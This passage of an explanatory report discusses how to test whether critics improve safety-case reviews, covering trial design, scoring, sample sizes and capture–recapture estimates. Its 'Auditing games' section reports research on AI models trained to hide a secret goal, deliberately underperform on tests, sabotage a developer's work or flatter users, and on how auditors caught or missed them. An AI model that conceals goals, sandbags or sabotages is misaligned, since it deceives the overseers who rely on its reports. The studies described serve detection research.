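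## Measuring whether an adversarial role improves the evidence

METR's before-and-after counts had no comparison group. Finding out whether a critic makes the difference requires comparing reviews that had a critic with similar reviews that didn't, and deciding beforehand what would count as an improvement.

### What to count

This table ranks the possible measures by how directly they bear on the quality of the evidence.

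| Measure | What a good result would mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence matches later events | The verdict deserves more trust | Serious accidents are rare |
| 2. Seeded flaws found | Reviewers notice real mistakes | Planted flaws may be easier to find |
| 3. Few false alarms | Authors can take each objection seriously | Someone has to judge every objection |
| 4. New tests run | There is more evidence | The tests may be uninformative |
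| 5. Claims narrowed | The case claims less than before | The system may be just as dangerous |
| 6. Number of objections | Very little | Reviewers can raise as many as they like |

Reviewers give the probability that each claim is true. The organisers later score their confidence by squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. If 70 of 100 claims turn out to be true, a reviewer who was 90 per cent sure of every one scores 0.25 on average, and a reviewer who was 70 per cent sure scores 0.21.

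Waiting for accidents would take too long. If 1 per cent of approved systems had a serious one, a team that approved 20 systems a year would see one every five years on average. Smaller events happen sooner, such as crews reporting a fault described as impossible in the safety case. If the organisers have planted flaws in the document, they know some claims are false and can score confidence in those claims immediately.

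Organisers can also use planted flaws to measure what reviewers find. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019) describes an experiment that scored people against a list of 48 known flaws in a design. Recall is the share of the known flaws that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reviewer's objections that are correct. Someone who raised 40 objections, 24 of them correct, would have a recall of 50 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. A trial needs both measures because a reviewer can raise recall by objecting to everything.

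The number of objections is a poor measure of whether an adversarial role improves the evidence. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted nine flaws in each of 47 software design documents and had AI systems review them. Two versions of a five-stage review found 45 and 47 per cent of the flaws, a difference that could easily be chance. But the second version raised about nine more objections per document that matched no planted flaw, so counting objections would have made it look much more thorough.

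In the main comparison, reviewers raised an average of 21 to 23 objections per document, and about 18 of them matched none of the flaws Farrag had planted. These were not necessarily false alarms, because some may have been about real mistakes by the original designers. Experts would have to judge whether each objection was valid, without knowing which team had raised it.

A new test should count as an improvement only if its result could have changed the verdict. Narrower claims should be counted with similar care, because narrowing a claim may not protect anyone, as in the insulin pump case.

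### A randomised trial

Suppose the organisers plant 20 flaws in the pump's safety case and recruit teams of four, each with six hours to review it. They assign each team at random to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | How the four people work |
|---|---|
| No critic | All four review the case together |
| Devil's advocate | One criticises the case on instruction, and the others must answer |
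| Authentic dissenter | One already doubts the case and argues their own view |
| Separate red team | Two search for flaws on their own, then report to the other two |

Every team has the same number of people and hours, because a team with a critic might otherwise find more flaws just by doing more work. Equal time also removes one real advantage of disagreement, since the groups that disagreed about the airline pilots did better partly because they talked for longer. The organisers could let some extra teams stop whenever they liked, to see how much the fixed time matters.

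Authentic dissenters are the hardest to arrange, because the organisers can't assign someone a belief. They could have everyone read a summary of the case and give a private verdict, then put one doubter in each dissenter team and none in the others. Doubters may also be better reviewers in general, so everyone should first take a short reviewing test on a different document.

Most earlier experiments on devil's advocates gave participants no stake. The organisers could create one by telling half the teams in each arrangement that the developer had hired them, as in the experiment with forensic experts. They could then see whether a critic reduces the bias that the stake produces.

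#### Which flaws to plant

How useful a critic appears depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Farrag used three kinds and gave some reviewers a record of the conversation in which the design had supposedly been agreed.

| Planted flaw | Found with the document alone | Found with the conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| Error visible in the document | 88% | 87% |
| Decision missing from the document | 62% | 95% |
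| Conflict with an agreement recorded only in the conversation | Under 1% | 98% |

The figure was under 1 per cent by design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict that a reviewer could spot from the document alone. The comparison still matters for safety cases, which can also have flaws that reading the document won't reveal. A critic of the Nimrod's safety case, for example, would have had to ask the crews how they used the hot duct. A trial that plants only errors visible in the document measures how carefully teams read. Some of the planted errors should contradict maintenance records or interviews, so that the organisers can see which teams check those sources.

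#### Keeping the scoring fair

Graders must decide whether a loosely worded objection matches a planted flaw, and they should not know which arrangement the team used. Organisers can also test the graders. Farrag's graders, which were also AI models, recognised 3,362 of 3,384 correct findings that Farrag had inserted, and wrongly credited 26 of 2,256 flaws that did not exist.

Some teams should receive a copy without mistakes, and everyone should know this is possible. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable work may struggle to stay attentive. Reviewers who know a document contains 20 mistakes will search harder than they would at work, so the trial would exaggerate how well they normally do.

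### How many teams it would take

For a comparison of two arrangements, the approximate number of teams needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference the organisers hope to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If d is 0.5, the formula gives 63, and a correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64. If teams typically find 10 of the 20 flaws, with a standard deviation of 3, the trial could detect an improvement of one and a half flaws.

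Four arrangements would therefore need 256 teams, or 1,024 people. At six hours each, that is about three and a half years of one person's working time, excluding the time to write the safety case and grade the answers. Comparing each of the three kinds of critic with no critic means making three comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive, and correcting for this increases the number needed to about 85 teams per arrangement. To detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, even a single comparison would need about 250 teams per arrangement.

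Earlier group experiments were much smaller. The study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey had about 17 groups per combination. At that size, a comparison of two combinations has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about one standard deviation or more.

It is easier to recruit enough participants for a trial of individual reviewers than for a trial of teams. *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on code review, needed at least 92 participants by its own calculation and recruited 106. In a trial of teams, members influence one another, so each team counts as one result. The same 106 people would make only 26 teams of four.

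#### Cheaper designs

Having each team review several safety cases makes its average score more reliable, so fewer teams are needed. If a team's scores on any two cases have a correlation of 0.5, each arrangement needs 40 teams reviewing four cases each, instead of 64 reviewing one each. Each additional case per team reduces the number of teams needed by less, and that number never falls below about 32.

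Comparing each team with itself further reduces the number of teams needed. With the same correlation, a comparison of two arrangements could use 34 teams instead of 128 if each team reviewed one case with a critic and another without. Half the teams should start with the critic, and each safety case should appear equally often in both conditions. However, a team that has just worked with a critic may keep questioning itself after the critic leaves, which would make the critic look less useful than they were.

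A company could also toss a coin to decide which of its real safety cases get a critic. At ten cases a year, it would take about 13 years to reach 128 cases, so several companies would have to pool their results.

### Estimating the flaws nobody found

In a real review, nobody knows how many flaws there are. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents found an average of 57 per cent of the defects. A team can estimate how many flaws it has missed with capture–recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals.

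Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of the whole population. Two reviewers can estimate the total number of flaws in the same way, by working separately and then comparing their lists.

If the first reviewer finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's flaws. Assuming that the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The general formula is

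estimated total = (first reviewer's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) / shared flaws

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared flaws. If the reviewers had shared 5 flaws instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 still to find. With 7 shared flaws, the total would be about 17, with 2 to find. False alarms also distort the estimate. If three of the first reviewer's unshared objections turned out to be wrong, removing them would lower it from 20 to 15.

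#### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. Suppose the document has 30 flaws, but 10 of them concern allergic reactions, a subject neither reviewer knows about. The reviewers would produce the same lists as before and estimate that 4 flaws remained, when the true number was 14. Reviewers with the same training, employer or favourite method are likely to miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

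A critic can also cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If one reviewer checks the electronics while a devil's advocate concentrates on how patients behave, only 2 flaws may appear on both lists. The same formula would give a total of 60, even if there were only 25. Capture–recapture is a bad way to compare teams with and without a critic because the critic's role changes the overlap between the lists.

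#### How well it worked for software

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several capture-recapture models on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents separately, and the researchers combined their defect lists to form imaginary teams of different sizes.

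The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error of at most 20 per cent and no wild overestimates. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but its typical error with three inspectors was still 27 per cent. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations also recommended this version, but that the field still needed practical experience with it.

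Planted flaws allow a similar calculation. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted flaws, a recall of 80 per cent, and also find 12 real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is 12/0.8, or 15. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the reviewers find only 40 per cent of real flaws, there are 30 in total, and 18 remain undiscovered instead of 3.

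Farrag's results fit that objection. The AI reviewers found 79 to 88 per cent of the planted errors that were visible in the document, but only 3 to 5 of 11 real flaws that developers had later corrected. Eleven flaws are too few for a precise comparison. Even so, a team should not assume that its recall on planted flaws applies to real ones.

Reviewers can also estimate how much they have missed. El Emam and colleagues asked 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom what share of the defects in a piece of code they had found. The median error in the defect totals calculated from their answers was zero, so they were not consistently too optimistic, although individuals could still be far off. The engineers were also inspecting code rather than defending a method they favoured.

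A safety team could reasonably use at least four separate reviewers, estimate how many flaws remain and treat that number as a minimum. A high estimate is then a good reason to keep looking, but the team would have only weak grounds for stopping if the estimate were low.

### Auditing games

AI developers have begun testing auditors on models with planted faults, where the organisers know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains why it is hard to get statistics from such tests. Nobody can take the same test twice, because they would already know the answer, and it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts.

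Anthropic therefore had an AI agent look for the hidden goal. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, and one of its weaknesses was fixating on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. A critic might also correct this fixation, but a fair test would have to give the critic's team as much computing power as the pooled agents.

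Later games added innocent models so that false alarms would count. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The team gave the three innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours, the auditing team had identified one of the two guilty models, missed the other, and accused all three innocent ones.

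The auditors then received up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the guilty model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. A team that accused every model without examining any would have scored the same, so a trial of critics has to count false alarms. Taylor and colleagues point out that one team and so few models can't establish a detection rate.

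Auditing worked better in an easier game, where the saboteurs weren't trying to avoid detection. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two innocent ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would do that about 3 per cent of the time. The automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur, because the incriminating examples were lost among thousands of transcripts in its overall summary. However, the study tested only one researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

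*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, avoids the problem of small samples. It used 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 attempts per set. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary chat, 58 per cent with the best tool and 22.3 per cent with the worst. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but did not help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not separate the useful results from the rest, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Similarly, a critic could find a real flaw without improving the safety case if the team does nothing about it.

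Sheshadri and colleagues let the investigator make ten final guesses and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. Their scores therefore measure detection but not false alarms, and a trial of critics would need a stricter scoring rule. With that change, researchers could use the same models to test an adversarial role cheaply, by adding a second AI agent to half of the attempts to challenge the investigator's favourite explanation. None of these games included a comparison of auditors with and without such a critic. The results would apply first to AI agents, which have no salary or reputation to protect.

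### How little anyone has tested safety-case methods

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial comparing safety-case review with and without a devil's advocate. There is also little evidence for other safety-case methods.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined 12 ways of calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Most proposals came with an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, but only two had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the examples, then looked for similar cases in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the 12 techniques. These counterexamples show that the techniques can fail, but measuring how often they fail would require an experiment or a historical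 study.

A trial of critics should therefore score reviewers' probabilities against known answers. Using one of these formulas to decide which team had the better-supported case would mean judging one untested method by another.

Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases work. The main review they discuss relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They say a trial would be expensive because a company would have to assure the same system twice, using different methods. How much a safety case helps may also depend on the system. A clearer safety argument might add little for an aircraft's familiar wheel brakes but help a lot with software that lets an aircraft taxi by itself.

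Expense is less of an obstacle to testing critics, because many teams can review copies of one finished safety case. But a six-hour exercise would leave out much of what happens in a real project, where authors may spend months responding to an objection.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared four language models as reviewers of safety cases and similar documents. The two best were useful assistants, but the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or made comments too general to help an author. Those models are now old, and the study did not compare different reviewing roles.

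One of the most detailed studies of a real system concerns the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues describe how four people built a safety case from public documents in about three months, listing reasons to doubt each claim. CERN's experts agreed that all 102 doubts the team considered relevant were relevant, and identified six that it had missed, giving a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 94 per cent. Ten of the doubts were about matters that the public documents did not cover in detail.

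The recall figure has the same weakness as capture–recapture. CERN's experts checked the team's own document, so any flaw that neither group thought of is missing from the total. Three of the four people worked for a company that specialises in safety cases, and nobody examined the same equipment by another method. The study is good evidence that a search for doubts can produce relevant ones, but not that it produces them better than an ordinary review does.

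Habli and colleagues would prefer experiments but think that careful case studies are more practical. They ask anyone who proposes a method to explain how it is supposed to work, so that researchers can check each step. A devil's advocate has to raise a sound doubt, the safety case's authors have to investigate it, and the investigation has to lead to a new test, a change to the system or a more accurate verdict. A company could record how many doubts reach each stage. If its critics raise plenty of sound doubts but the authors investigate hardly any, finding better critics won't solve the problem.
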